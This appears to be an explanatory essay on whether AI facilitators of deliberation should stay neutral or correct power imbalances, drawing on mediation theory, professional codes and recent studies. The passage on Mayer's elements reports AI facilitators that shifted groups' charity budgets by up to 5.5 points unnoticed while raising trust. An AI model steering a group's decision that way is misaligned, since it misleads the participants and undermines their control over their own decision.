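# Should AI deliberation facilitators stay neutral or correct power imbalances between parties?

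## What a facilitator does, and what neutrality and power mean

A facilitator runs a discussion between other people without deciding the matter for them. Facilitators work in citizens' assemblies, peacebuilding, company meetings and private disputes, and until recently nearly all of them were human. A mediator is a facilitator who helps parties in a dispute reach a voluntary agreement. Computer programs now do parts of both jobs, often using a large language model, a kind of AI that reads and writes text. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) collected 50 uses of AI in public participation from 22 countries and found that most governments were still running pilots or one-off projects.

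The parties in these discussions often have unequal power, as when a government talks with its citizens or a majority with a minority. Mediators have argued since the early 1980s about whether to treat such parties alike or to help the weaker one, and anyone who builds or deploys an AI facilitator now has to answer the same question.

### From the question to the joint statement

Practitioners disagree about what facilitation is. *Facilitation in the AI Era* (Beacock and Saltz, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 professionals on six continents, conducted for Jigsaw, a research unit at Google. Some saw themselves as conductors, some as referees, and others as people who "hold" a group while it thinks. But they agreed that most of the work is design, and that much of it happens before the group meets.

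A facilitated discussion starts with a convener, the body that commissions it, sets its question and receives its result. A human facilitator can argue with the convener about a badly framed question, but a language model usually receives the question as a few lines in its instructions, or prompt, beside a description of its role. Those lines can leave much unspecified. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, for example, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave three lightweight commercial models the same short prompt, which told them to help a group agree but not how to do it.

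The facilitator then invites contributions, and the model mostly translates, transcribes and rewords them. OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, a chapter of the same report, gives the example of the Conference on the Future of Europe, which used machine translation to accept submissions in all 24 official EU languages. The Swiss city of Lugano transcribed and analysed around 2,500 spoken and written-up statements on self-driving vehicles.

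A facilitator can manage turns without much intelligence. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), participants have 15 seconds to press a raise-hand button, and the program then puts those who pressed it in random order. An automated facilitator named Alice shared out speaking time among 514 Chileans who discussed pensions and healthcare online in 2021.

The facilitator also supplies information, which a model can do by answering questions or by putting a technical document into plain words. Beacock and Saltz add that everybody in the group should get the same information, whatever the format. The facilitator then summarizes the discussion, which a model can do from the transcript. In a 2025 test, the British government's tool Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations into themes, did well at finding themes but struggled to identify the ones it had missed. Finally, someone has to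 draft a joint statement or choose between drafts, which systems such as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine can do.

Much depends on when the facilitator steps in. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks a group chat for new messages every ten seconds. When it finds one, a language model scores three possible moves from 0 to 100 for how much each would help: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or a devil's advocate message that raises an alternative. If the best score is above 70, the model writes the message, but the program discards it if somebody has spoken in the meantime. In the experiment, groups of three had to pick the best of three job candidates, and some of the facts were each known to only one member. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of the facilitated groups, against 32.6% of the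 groups without a facilitator. The model was not given the right answer.

Other models have worse timing. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, 2026) gave human experts and six open-source models short excerpts from discussions and asked whether a facilitator should intervene. The humans mostly advised against it, while the models were far too eager to intervene. That judgement assumes human caution is the right benchmark, though researchers have no settled definition of a facilitative intervention. Still, each extra message could tilt the discussion.

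### Two unequal discussions

In the first of two invented cases, a city and a tenants' association must divide a redevelopment budget of 100 units. The city wants to spend the money on streets and new commercial buildings, while the tenants want repairs to their flats. The city also convened the talks, so it is both a party to the dispute and the facilitator's client.

In the second case, a panel of five residents has to write a joint recommendation on closing a shopping street to cars. Four members want to close it and one does not. The lone member may be right or wrong.

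A power imbalance is a difference between parties that affects what each can obtain. It comes in several kinds:

- Fallback, meaning what a party gets if the talks fail. The city can shelve the project and lose little, while the tenants go on living under leaking roofs.
- Money and staff. The city sends a lawyer and a planner on paid time; the association sends two volunteers after work.
- Knowledge. The city's engineers know what the repairs would cost, and the tenants have to guess.
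- Fluency. A tenant who argues in a second language gets less across in the same five minutes.
- Numbers. Four panel members can outvote the fifth, and they can also make the same point four times.
- Control of the process. The city wrote the question, picked the dates and will decide what to do with the result.

These need not all favor the same party. The lone panel member might own the biggest shop on the street, and the tenants might together have enough votes to worry the mayor. So no facilitator, human or machine, can follow the instruction "help the weaker party" until someone specifies which kind of weakness counts.

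A language model is also limited to the text it receives. The facilitator in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) worked from the shared transcript and some general instructions. A model in that position can detect that a tenant has gone quiet, but not that the tenants have a terrible fallback, unless somebody mentions it.

### Neutral, impartial, multipartial

People use "neutrality" and "impartiality" loosely, so stricter definitions are useful. Kluwer Mediation Blog's *Is Mediator Neutrality Holding Us Back in Conflict Resolution* (2025) notes that some mediators use "neutrality" to mean having no earlier tie to the parties and "impartiality" to mean behaving without bias, while others treat the two as synonyms.

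Outcome neutrality means neither having nor pushing a preference about what the parties agree to. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* aimed for this by barring its facilitator from making direct recommendations, so that the group would feel the decision was its own.

Impartiality means freedom from favouritism, and a facilitator shows it by applying the same rules to everyone in the same situation. It is a firm professional duty. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), issued by the American Bar Association, American Arbitration Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, require a mediator who cannot be impartial to withdraw. A facilitator can be impartial or neutral without being both. A mediator who refuses to help draft any deal that breaks housing law, whichever side proposes it, is impartial but not neutral, because they have a view about outcomes. A facilitator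 with no interest in how the 100 units are allocated is neutral, but might still fail to be impartial by cutting the tenants off more often because they ramble.

Multipartiality means actively supporting every party in turn. Science of Intelligence's *Multipartiality in academia* traces the idea to the conflict researcher Friedrich Glasl and contrasts it with neutrality in the sense of standing back and keeping silent. A multipartial facilitator would help the association sharpen its proposal and then do the same for the city. Soliya, a dialogue organisation, asks its facilitators to be both multipartial and neutral about content, so it at least intends the two to be compatible.

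Multipartiality also has a stronger sense. *Balancing Social Power in Dialogue* (Zappella, 2007), a handout for facilitators at the University of Michigan, contrasts multipartiality with impartiality and describes its purpose as balancing social power. Everyday Democracy's *Multipartial Facilitation Overview* (2026) similarly directs attention to voices that the dominant story leaves out. A clearer name for this is equalising, which means deliberately treating parties differently to reduce the effect of a power imbalance. Supporting each side in turn does not reliably do this, because the gap grows if the city makes better use of the help than the tenants do.

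Gaffney observes in *Impartiality and Neutrality in Mediation* that a mediator who supports a weaker party puts both neutrality and impartiality at risk, and offers "multipartial" as a better description of the role. The new term helps if the mediator supports both sides, but support that goes mainly to one side still conflicts with impartiality.

### Mayer's five elements, and which of them fit a machine

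In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Neutrality*, Mayer (2012) divides neutrality into five elements: structure, behaviour, emotion, perception and intention. Mayer, a practising mediator, was commenting on the long debate between Lawrence Susskind and Joseph Stulberg over whether mediators are responsible for the fairness of outcomes.

Structural neutrality concerns a mediator's ties and interests. A mediator who owns shares in one of the parties is not neutral, however fair-minded. Mayer's subtler example is a mediator who gets regular work from the large law firm on one side and will never see the small firm on the other side again. An AI facilitator raises much the same problem, except that the ties belong to the companies behind it. A software vendor that hopes the city will renew its contract has a reason to favor the city, just as Mayer's mediator has a reason to favor the large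 law firm.

Behaviour means any action by a facilitator that favours one side, such as leaking a party's bottom line or letting one side talk longer. This element applies best to a machine. A program doesn't make eye contact, but it can leave a full record, and anyone with the log can check whom it nudged and how much space each side got in the summary.

Emotional neutrality is harder. Mayer admits to liking some parties more than others, and he thinks a mediator handles this best by being honest about it. Whether language models feel anything is disputed, but they can have leanings that nobody wrote into their instructions, such as a tendency, picked up from training text, to treat official prose as more reasonable than angry prose. In its guidance on AI tools, Soliya argues that AI has biases but lacks the self-awareness to recognise and work on them. If so, honest introspection won't correct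 a model's leanings, and someone else has to check for them. Mayer also warns that mediators overcompensate, doing so much for the party they dislike that they treat the one they favour unfairly. Developers who try to train a leaning out of a model could plausibly overcompensate in the same way.

Perception is whether the parties believe the facilitator is neutral. It applies equally to machines, since people still do the perceiving. But it is a poor guide to whether the facilitator is neutral in other respects. Parisi and colleagues had groups of three divide a real donation budget between charities, and their AI facilitators shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which these shifts occurred.

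Mayer finds intention the clearest element of neutrality. He argues that nobody can be completely neutral, but a mediator can sincerely aim to be fair. With an AI facilitator, it makes most sense to look for that aim in the people who chose the model and wrote its instructions. One advantage is that outsiders can read a prompt but not a mediator's mind. However, a model may not follow its prompt, so a good prompt proves little about how the model behaves.

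### Five degrees of intervention

Mayer argues more broadly that no playing field is level and every intervention advantages someone. Even doing nothing helps the dominant party, just as stopping it from dominating helps the other. That seems right, but interventions still differ. A time limit that happens to suit the city is not the same as a redraft meant to raise the tenants' share. A facilitator needs a way to say how far its intervention goes.

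*Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (2025), a survey of the field, found no agreed taxonomy of interventions, only an informal, escalating scale of responses to misconduct, from mild reminders to discipline. Five degrees of intervention are enough for questions of power.

| Degree | What it means | An example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Same rules for all | Every party gets identical treatment | The city and the tenants each get ten minutes and the same briefing |
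| 2. Removing barriers | The facilitator clears away an obstacle for whoever faces it | It translates the budget papers for tenants who cannot read them |
| 3. Unequal help to take part | One party gets more assistance in making its case | It helps the association turn complaints into a costed proposal, and leaves the city to its own staff |
| 4. Unequal weight on content | One party's points get more prominence than the discussion gave them | Its summary gives the lone panel member's objection as much room as the view of the other four |
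| 5. Pressing for an outcome | The facilitator pushes the parties towards a particular result | It keeps proposing new splits until the tenants' share rises |

The second degree is ordinary professional practice. The American Bar Association and its partners, who make impartiality a duty, also advise mediators to explore adjustments for a party who has trouble understanding or taking part. People start to disagree at the third degree, where what triggers the help matters a great deal. The system that Córdova and colleagues built nudges anyone who has gone quiet. The help is unequal, but the rule is the same for everybody, so the system can still be impartial. A program that nudged people because they were tenants would need a different defence. At the fourth degree, the facilitator changes what the group reads about its own discussion. It may still have no view about the result, but its influence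 on the result is hard to deny. At the fifth degree, it gives up outcome neutrality.

A facilitator chooses among these degrees again at every step of the discussion, and even the first degree leaves something to decide. In the panel of five, equal time for each person leaves most of the airtime with the majority, while equal time for each position gives the lone member as much as the other four together. Both are "the same rule for all". To inform the parties, the facilitator can give both sides the city's cost estimates, explain them to the tenants, or find the tenants their own engineer. A summary can report how many people held a view or how good their reasons were. A joint statement can record the dissent in a sentence, in a paragraph, or not at all.

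One system can therefore be at the first degree for turns and the fourth for summaries, quite possibly without its convener noticing. *The Myth of Neutrality*, an article from the facilitators' professional association, IAF, makes a similar point about human facilitators. Its author pushes no opinions on content but is "never neutral on process", because process determines who speaks and whose perspective shapes the outcome. The convener's question is also part of that process. If the city asks how the 100 units should be divided, both sides start with a claim to them. But if it asks how much it can spare for repairs, the tenants start as petitioners, and a facilitator that treats everyone identically will not change that.

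## The dispute among mediators: neutrality about outcomes or responsibility for fairness

Mediators still debate whether they should do anything about that kind of disadvantage, largely in terms set in 1981. That year the *Vermont Law Review* published an article by Lawrence Susskind, who taught urban planning at MIT, and a reply by Joseph Stulberg, a mediator with a law degree. When the two discussed the subject again on a panel in 2011, neither had changed his position much.

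### Susskind: the mediator answers for the result

Susskind's *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem* (1981) is about disputes over dams, power plants and wetlands, which American mediators had only recently begun to handle. They had borrowed their idea of the job from labour relations. A wage dispute has two sides, the law settles who speaks for each, both want to avoid a strike, and they will face each other again in a few years. If both are pleased with the deal and it holds, people assume the mediator did well. Susskind argued that little of this is true of a dispute over a dam. The parties are many and hard to identify, some would be happy for the talks to fail, and some of the people who will live with the result are absent from the talks or not yet born.

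Susskind examined three settlements. In one, a congressman brokered a deal over the Foothills water project near Denver. Local environmental groups joined only after the main parties had agreed on the basics, and water users had no chance to choose a representative, although the deal might leave them short of water. In another, a Massachusetts power station switched from oil to coal. The negotiators did not seriously consider staying with oil, and Susskind expected that acid rain in the Northeast might get worse. The mediators in all three cases were energetic and knew the subject, but above all they wanted a deal that the negotiating parties would accept.

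Susskind thought the parties' acceptance was a poor test of a settlement. A powerful party can hold out until the others see that they will get either a small gain or nothing, and then everyone signs, though "with unequal degrees of enthusiasm". He instead proposed seven criteria, adapted from the negotiation scholar Roger Fisher. A settlement should look fair to the community, leave no joint gain unclaimed, fit past practice, set a good precedent, come quickly and cheaply, improve relations between the parties, and be one they willingly comply with. From these he concluded that a mediator should make sure that absent people with a stake are represented and protected, that the agreement is as fair and stable as possible, and that it sets a constructive precedent.

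These duties call for different kinds of action. A mediator should probably refuse a case where power is so unequal that a mutually acceptable agreement is unlikely, and should probably leave if one party wants an unjust deal. Mediators may also have to build up a weaker party's ability to negotiate, which is the third degree of intervention. Susskind wanted public funds to pay for experts to represent weaker parties. But a duty to ensure fair agreements could take a mediator to the fifth degree, pressing for an outcome. Susskind conceded that a mediator who intervened forcefully might no longer appear neutral and might lose the parties' trust, but he still thought a passive mediator would fail the wider community.

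### Stulberg's first reply: secrets and philosopher-kings

Stulberg (1981), in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, replied that Susskind had described a job other than mediation. He gave one practical and one political reason for neutrality.

The practical reason is that parties tell a neutral mediator things they would not tell each other, such as what they would trade or that their own side is split. Suppose a team is pressing a demand only to satisfy one of its factions. A mediator who knows this can argue in front of everyone for dropping the demand, and the team can give way without losing face. A party would be foolish to confide in a mediator who wanted a particular result, because the mediator might use the information to pressure them. The congressman in the Denver case had that problem, and the parties also had to guess how his political needs affected his advice. If the deal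 depended on his influence, it could fail if his career faltered.

The political reason is that Stulberg could not see what would give a mediator, even one who knew every technical option and the preferences of everyone affected, the right to hold the parties to an agreement that misses no joint gain. Without all that knowledge, the mediator could not even be sure that an agreement met this standard. He compared the arrangement to inviting philosopher-kings into the affairs of citizens. The mediator also does not know who the absent people are or what they would have said. If a dispute affects the public so widely that the people at the table should not settle it alone, Stulberg would send it to a different procedure, such as a court, a legislature or a referendum.

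His neutral mediator takes an active part. In one of his examples, an angry neighbour demands that a "young hoodlum" stop playing his stereo between 11 at night and 7 in the morning. The mediator presents this to the young man as a proposal that he may play it every day from 7 in the morning until 11 at night. The mediator also chooses the order of topics and acts as an "agent of reality", who tells a party that the other side will not concede and makes it reconsider how much power it has. In the redevelopment talks, the mediator would tell the tenants, accurately, that the city can walk away more easily than they can. The tenants would then lower their demand, even though the mediator had favoured nobody.

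Stulberg does set a limit. If an employer and a union agree on a racially discriminatory hiring policy, the mediator should ask them whether it is legal, whether they would want everyone to act on the same principle, whether their own members will accept it, and whether it serves their interests. If they persist, the mediator can withdraw, acting as a private person with a conscience. Stulberg and Susskind would therefore both let a mediator withdraw over a bad enough deal, but they disagree about whether the mediator may stay and change it. Withdrawing also affects the parties, because it returns the weaker one to its fallback.

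### The landlord, the tenant and the blue paint

Stulberg (2012) went further in *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?*, arguing that justice requires mediators to be neutral about outcomes and that impartiality cannot take the place of this neutrality.

His main example is a tenant who has paid no rent for two months because her landlord painted the walls white. She had asked for dark blue and says the landlord agreed to it when they signed the lease. In most American courts she would lose. A mediator could help the two look for a deal in which she buys the blue paint and does the work, the landlord may repaint at her expense six months before the lease ends, and in return the landlord forgives the missing rent. Or the mediator could tell her that everyone knows the rules, that she owes the money, and that only a payment plan is left to discuss.

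The mediator who insists on the rules is impartial but not neutral about the outcome. They would press the landlord just as hard if the complaint were about missing heat and hot water, which usually does justify paying less rent. Stulberg objects that a rule can be unfair or discriminatory even when it is applied evenly. Similarly, a language model that applies its prompt identically to everyone would pass a test of impartiality however bad the prompt was.

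He does not want mediators to ignore the law. They may ask a husband why the official child-support guidelines should not settle what he pays, but they may not insist that the guidelines decide the matter.

### Three kinds of procedural justice

Stulberg explains why they may not insist by drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished three ways a procedure can be just.

- In perfect procedural justice, people know what a fair result is before they start, and the procedure always produces it. Two children want equal slices of a cake, so one cuts and the other chooses first.
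- In imperfect procedural justice, people know the right result but the procedure sometimes misses it. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and free the innocent, but it also has rules protecting what spouses tell each other, and these can get in the way.
- In pure procedural justice, there is no separate standard for the result. Whatever a fair procedure produces is fair. Rawls's own illustration was gambling: after a series of fair bets, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is.

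If mediation were of the perfect or imperfect kind, a mediator who knew the right result would have grounds to push for it. Stulberg holds that good mediation is of the pure kind. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Mediation should be fair in both its process and its outcome.
2. Impartiality does not secure this, because the rules a mediator applies may be unfair.
3. A mediator has no authority to impose an outside standard of what the parties should agree.
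4. If the process meets certain conditions, whatever the parties accept is fair.
5. A mediator who pushes for an outcome takes the decision away from the parties and so spoils the process.

Stulberg makes the same complaint about Susskind's later position. At the 2011 panel, Susskind said a good outcome is one that the parties see as fair, that they reach efficiently, and that is stable and wise. Stulberg accepts all of this except "wise", which he thinks reintroduces an outside standard.

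The fourth step bears most of the weight, and Stulberg supports it with six conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Voluntariness | Each party can decide for itself between at least two courses of action |
| Inalienability | Nobody can sign away a basic freedom for good, for instance by becoming a servant for life in return for food and shelter |
| Publicity | The parties could in principle publish the deal, which excludes arrangements such as paying people off the books |
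| Dignity and respect | People affected by the outcome can take part, and everyone can discuss what matters to them |
| Informed decisions | The parties have some way of getting adequate information |
| Toleration | People with deeply opposed values can negotiate without first changing their views |

The conditions are fairly demanding. They would justify translating the budget papers for the tenants and telling them what repairs cost. The inalienability condition also rules out some agreements because of their content, so Stulberg's neutrality about outcomes is limited.

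### "Not a justice one"

None of the six conditions concerns what each party can do if they don't reach an agreement. If the city offers to patch a few roofs, the tenants can take the offer or go on living with the leaks. Because they have two courses of action, their choice is voluntary under Stulberg's definition.

He addresses part of the problem in a footnote to the condition about dignity, where he writes that a difference in power might lead one party to refuse to discuss what the other wants to examine. He calls this a practical and important challenge, "but not a justice one".

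This is hard to reconcile with the condition it is attached to. Stulberg says there that if the rules arbitrarily restrict the topics, matters of fundamental importance to one party may never come up, and that this is a failure of dignity and respect. If the city refuses to discuss repairs, they don't come up either, so the effect on the tenants is almost the same. Stulberg could reply that negotiation is voluntary, so the city may decline a topic, and a mediator who forced it onto the agenda would be overriding one party to help the other. That seems right for two neighbours of similar means. But when the parties are unequal, the freedom to refuse gives an advantage to the party that has less need of an agreement.

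Stulberg gets limited support from Rawls, because Rawls thought pure procedural justice required a background of just institutions. In his gambling example, the winnings are fair only if the gamblers placed their bets freely and on fair terms. So a procedure can make its result fair only if the parties' starting positions are also fair. Stulberg could say that fixing those positions is a job for housing law and elections, not for mediators. That division of labour is reasonable, but it supports a weaker conclusion than his, namely that a good mediation adds no injustice to what was already there.

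In another footnote, Stulberg writes that if mediation kept producing racially segregated schools with very unequal budgets, he would call those results unjust on grounds of political liberty and equal treatment. That too looks a lot like an outside standard for outcomes, at least for the worst cases.

Stulberg's claim that nobody gave the mediator the right to choose how the 100 units are divided still stands. He is not neutral about process, however. He imagines government agencies that want a mediator for a conflict over farmers who shoot wolves, with only officials at the table and the federal government paying the whole fee. He would challenge both arrangements, and would refuse the job if he thought it denied the other affected people a meaningful say. But in his view, a mediator who accepts a flawed process may not compensate by steering the parties towards an outcome. If a court allows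 only 45 minutes for a custody dispute, the mediator still may not push the parents towards a particular plan. The mediator's main chance to deal with unequal power therefore comes before the talks start.

### Mayer, and three critics of neutral talk

Mayer, who sat on the 2011 panel, thinks both men promise too much. In his view, mediators cannot guarantee fair outcomes and usually cannot prevent them. Nor can they be neutral in their effects, since every intervention shifts power between the parties. He adds that professing no interest in the outcome often gives a mediator more influence. He also doubts that clients hire mediators for their neutrality. He thinks they want help with a conflict, and that in many cultures an unconnected outsider would be a strange person to ask.

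Stulberg has a good answer to the point that mediators affect outcomes. He accepts that they do, since he calls the mediator a catalyst and scoffs at the idea of the mediator as a non-entity, but he demands that the mediator not aim at a particular result. A mediator who stops all interruptions, including those by the city's lawyer, may well raise the tenants' share but has not chosen what that share should be. Mayer's objection still means that a mediator whose methods keep favouring the same kind of party cannot defend those methods by claiming to have done nothing.

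Mayer's less discussed worry is that mediation may draw weaker parties away from better sources of power. He has no doubt that some people in his own cases would have done better in the long run by fighting, though he cannot say which ones. The tenants might get more from a lawsuit or a rent strike than from months of well-run meetings.

Other critics looked at the conversation itself. Sara Cobb and Janet Rifkin argued in *Practice and Paradox* (1991) that mediators use "neutrality" for two conflicting practices: keeping their distance from both sides, and siding with each in turn to maintain a balance. (*Neutrality in 2020* calls Stulberg's 1981 article foundational but questions whether practitioners today mean by neutrality what he meant.) Cobb and Rifkin also argued that whoever tells their story first tends to set the terms, and the other party ends up defending itself within that story.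 Even-handed questions about the story can entrench it further. The best reply is that a mediator can deal with this without taking a view on who should win, by collecting both accounts in writing before either side hears the other. This is particularly easy for software.

Hilary Astor, an Australian legal scholar, agreed that mediators cannot be completely neutral. Her *Mediator Neutrality* (2007) suggested that they should try to maximise the parties' own control over the dispute. A defender of Stulberg would reply that the parties are often fighting over control, as when the city uses its hold on the agenda to keep the tenants' topic off it. The mediator would then have to decide whose control to extend, which would reintroduce partisanship. Astor's idea works better as a way to check whether help that a mediator has already decided to give leaves the person more able to decide or makes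 the decision for them.

Trina Grillo's *The Mediation Alternative* (1991) is about custody mediation required by courts. Mediators urged separating couples to stop blaming each other and plan for the future. The rule applied to both parents, but it put a parent with something serious in the past to raise at a greater disadvantage and turned her anger into an obstacle. Defenders of mediation answered that Grillo had collected stories of bad mediators, that many of the problems were older than mediation, and that she exaggerated its power and danger. They may be right about the stories, but competent mediators can also ask people to look forward, and a model instructed to keep a discussion constructive would plausibly put the angriest tenant in the room at the same disadvantage.

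### Whether weaker parties do worse

Much of this dispute depends on whether weaker parties get less from mediation than they would from a judge. In 1985, Richard Delgado and colleagues predicted that members of minorities would get less, because formal procedure restrains prejudice that people express in informal talk.

The best-known test took place at the Metropolitan Court (MetroCourt) in Albuquerque, New Mexico. In the early 1990s, Michele Hermann, Gary LaFree, Christine Rack and Mary Beth West compared around 600 small claims there, some mediated and some decided by a judge, to see how the money awarded or agreed varied with the ethnicity and sex of the people involved. Minority claimants tended to receive less than white claimants, and minority respondents tended to pay more. The gap was wider in mediation. After the researchers controlled for differences between the cases, ethnicity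 still explained results in mediation but not in cases decided by a judge. The evidence that women did worse was much weaker.

The mediators worked in pairs, and when both members of a pair belonged to a minority, the disadvantage for minority claimants disappeared. This suggests that something in the mediation sessions produced the gap, but the cause is unclear. The white mediators may have treated people differently, or the parties may have bargained differently in front of them. The comparison also rests on only part of the mediated cases, and because people have to agree to a mediated settlement, the settled cases are not a random sample of disputes.

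Minority participants were nonetheless more satisfied with mediation than white participants were, which is a good reason not to use satisfaction surveys as evidence of fair treatment. People similarly reported trusting the AI facilitators that shifted their charity budgets.

The MetroCourt result is over thirty years old and comes from one court, and evidence from elsewhere is less discouraging. Stulberg reports that Mayer said at the 2011 panel that the outcomes of divorce mediation do not differ notably from those that couples reach in other ways. This is an experienced practitioner's summary, and similar averages could hide a group that does badly. Amy Holtzworth-Munroe, Connie Beck, Amy Applegate and colleagues (2021) also ran a randomised trial with separating parents who had reported high levels of violence between them. They compared ordinary litigation with two forms of mediation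 that kept the parents apart, one in separate rooms and one by video. They concluded that mediation with strong safety measures and well-trained staff can be a suitable alternative to court if both parents are willing.

The trial and the MetroCourt study measured different things, so their findings do not contradict each other. Together they suggest the design of a mediation affects weaker parties a good deal. Neither tested whether a mediator would improve matters by deliberately favouring the weaker side.

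### What the professional codes require

The codes have moved towards the critics' position, though not as far as Susskind wanted. In their general standards of 2005, the American Bar Association, American Arbitration Association and Association for Conflict Resolution require mediators to be impartial but do not mention a duty of neutrality, an omission that Stulberg says he regrets. The three organizations also concede that a mediator cannot personally ensure that each party has made a free and informed choice.

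The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts (AFCC) and the American Bar Association's family lawyers appointed a task force in 2022 to revise the separate standards for family cases. AFCC's resulting *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025) is much more explicit about power. It uses "shall" for what a mediator must do, "should" for what they are expected to do unless they have a very strong reason not to, and "may" for what they can choose to do.

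| Matter | 2005 general standards | 2025 family standards |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | Freedom from favouritism, bias or prejudice | The same freedom from favouritism and bias, plus a commitment to assist all participants |
| A party who struggles to take part | The mediator should explore accommodations | The mediator shall address whatever undermines participation, including past abuse, literacy, language and financial pressure |
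| Finding out about barriers | No required interview | The mediator shall meet each party separately and in confidence |
| Only one side has a lawyer present | No specific rule | The mediator should consider the disparity, and may pause, bring in support or end the mediation |
| A very unfair agreement | No specific rule | The mediator should suspend or end the mediation if the terms seem unconscionable or unsafe |

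The family standards still require impartiality, so under them a mediator can evidently address financial pressure on one party without favouring that party. This makes most sense if the help is a response to a barrier that either side could have faced. In the examples given for a party without a lawyer, the mediator makes room for someone else to argue that party's case rather than arguing it themselves. When an agreement looks unconscionable, the mediator stops, and the standards do not provide for the mediator to write a better one. A mediator also "shall never pressure parties into settlement". The standards therefore require the second degree of intervention, permit some of the third, and do not include the fifth.

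According to the foreword, dated July 2025, the American Bar Association's policymaking body, the House of Delegates, would consider the family standards in February 2026. The association's *2026 Midyear Meeting Daily Journal* (2026) does not list them among the items that came before the House on 9 February, so the delegates neither approved nor rejected them at that meeting. The councils of two of the association's sections had already endorsed them, as had AFCC and two other mediators' organisations. Neither code has the force of law unless a court or regulator adopts it.

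### What carries over to an AI facilitator

Everyone in this debate had in mind a human mediator whom the parties accept and who can withdraw, knows the subject and is identified by name. A language model has only some of these traits.

An AI facilitator needs the parties' consent, as a human mediator does, but a convener cannot take that consent for granted. Stulberg defines a mediator as someone the parties invite or accept, and he lets mediators offer their services uninvited if the parties are free to refuse. An AI facilitator is usually chosen by the convener, and in the redevelopment talks the convener is also the party the tenants are negotiating with. Under the 2025 standards, which count large language models as technology, a mediator should explain a technology's benefits, problems and alternatives, and get informed consent from all parties before using it. But these provisions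 were written for a human mediator using a tool. If the software runs the session alone, somebody else has to do the explaining, and a tenant who must choose between an AI session and no session gives only weak consent.

Stulberg's argument about secrets has a similar gap, because it works only if confidences stay with the mediator. Before the tenants tell a model what they would settle for, they need to know whether anyone at the city can read the log.

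A party to a private dispute who walks out stops the agreement, but when a resident walks out of a panel of five, the panel loses one member and the convener still gets its recommendation. That makes it harder to excuse a pushy facilitator by saying that people can always say no, a defence Stulberg rejects even for human mediators because it would excuse almost anything. The mediator's own right to leave, which Susskind, Stulberg and the codes all rely on as the remedy for an unjust process, is even harder to carry over to an AI facilitator. Developers can program a model to halt under stated conditions, but a convener who dislikes the interruption may be able to edit the conditions or switch to another model. A halt would protect the weaker party only if it brought in a human who does not answer to the convener.

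Competence is the easiest premise to carry over to AI. Stulberg and Susskind both want a mediator who understands the substance, and Stulberg says a mediator who doesn't may do actual harm. A current model can explain a city budget or a roofing estimate at any level of detail, which many human mediators could not. The private interview that the family standards require is harder to carry over. A model can conduct one, but its developers would have to show that people disclose fear or money trouble to it, and that it recognises what they disclose.

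Personal accountability, which Susskind defined as the ability of those affected to chastise, sue or fire the mediator, does not transfer to AI at all. Chastising a model has no effect, and a city that stops using one leaves the same system running in other cities. Those who can answer for it are the convener, the vendor and the developer. Susskind faced a milder version of this problem, because many environmental mediators took only one case, so the threat of dismissal meant little to them. His suggested remedies could also apply to AI: contracts that spell out the mediator's duties, supervision by courts or public agencies, and a requirement to disclose in advance the mediator's views on protecting underrepresented groups.

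Stulberg's question about authority is more pressing for AI because a popular model could apply one private theory of fairness to thousands of housing disputes at once, while a human mediator's theory affects only one caseload. This is a reason to be wary of giving a model Susskind's full duty to make outcomes fair, and an equally good reason to make its developer publish any theory of fairness the model applies.

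## When one party is a government or a majority

Stulberg doubted that anyone had given mediators the right to decide what a fair settlement is. His doubt carries more weight when one party is an elected council, because voters gave the council a right to decide. Voters can also remove the council, and it answers to people who will never attend a meeting about the 100 units. A majority has a similar but weaker claim, since four residents outnumber one if each counts equally. A facilitator that corrected every imbalance would therefore sometimes reduce power that a party had gained through an election.

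### Advantages a facilitator may correct

Winning an election or holding a majority gives a party the right to decide, but not the right to control the discussion beforehand. The four panel members who want to close the street can outvote the fifth, but that doesn't entitle them to four fifths of the speaking time or to a record that omits the fifth member's reasons for disagreeing. How much space a joint statement should give that dissent is a separate question. Likewise, the council's right to refuse to pay for the tenants' roofs doesn't allow it to report falsely that the tenants were content.

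The city's other advantages have much less to do with authority. Its planner writes better memos than the tenants, and its engineers know the repair costs while the tenants have to guess. Voters didn't approve these advantages. The engineers' expertise should still carry some weight, because an estimate's accuracy doesn't depend on who produced it, but a facilitator can object if the tenants can't see or check the estimate.

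| Advantage | What it fairly gives its holder | What a facilitator may correct |
|---|---|---|
| Election | The final decision, within the law | A false picture of what residents told the council |
| Numbers | Victory if the group votes | Repetition that crowds out the minority's reasons |
| Staff and expertise | Better-prepared proposals | The lack of comparable help for the other side |
| Secrecy | Protection of personal data or open bids | The withholding of costs that the other side needs to know |
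| Fluency | Very little | Jargon, language and format |
| Control of the agenda | A say in what the council is willing to act on | A question that keeps the main dispute out of the discussion |

The legitimate advantages have limits too. An election gives a council less authority over people who could not vote in it. Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009), in *Deliberative democracy and inequality*, count people without voting rights or legal standing among the disempowered. If many of the tenants are foreign nationals without a vote, the city can't cite its mandate as a reason to ignore them. A panel majority also carries less weight when the panel consists of whoever had a free evening, because the council can learn little about the city's views from it, even if four members out of five agree.

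Who is disadvantaged also depends on the subject. *Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity* (Abdullah, Karpowitz and Raphael, 2016) distinguishes people whom the political system has long disadvantaged from people who are weak only on the issue at hand, such as affluent American teenagers in a debate about school limits on student speech. A third group is disadvantaged by the discussion itself, because it is combative, abstract or in an unfamiliar language. A facilitator has the clearest case for correcting disadvantages that the discussion creates, because it runs the discussion.

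### Why equal treatment may favour the powerful

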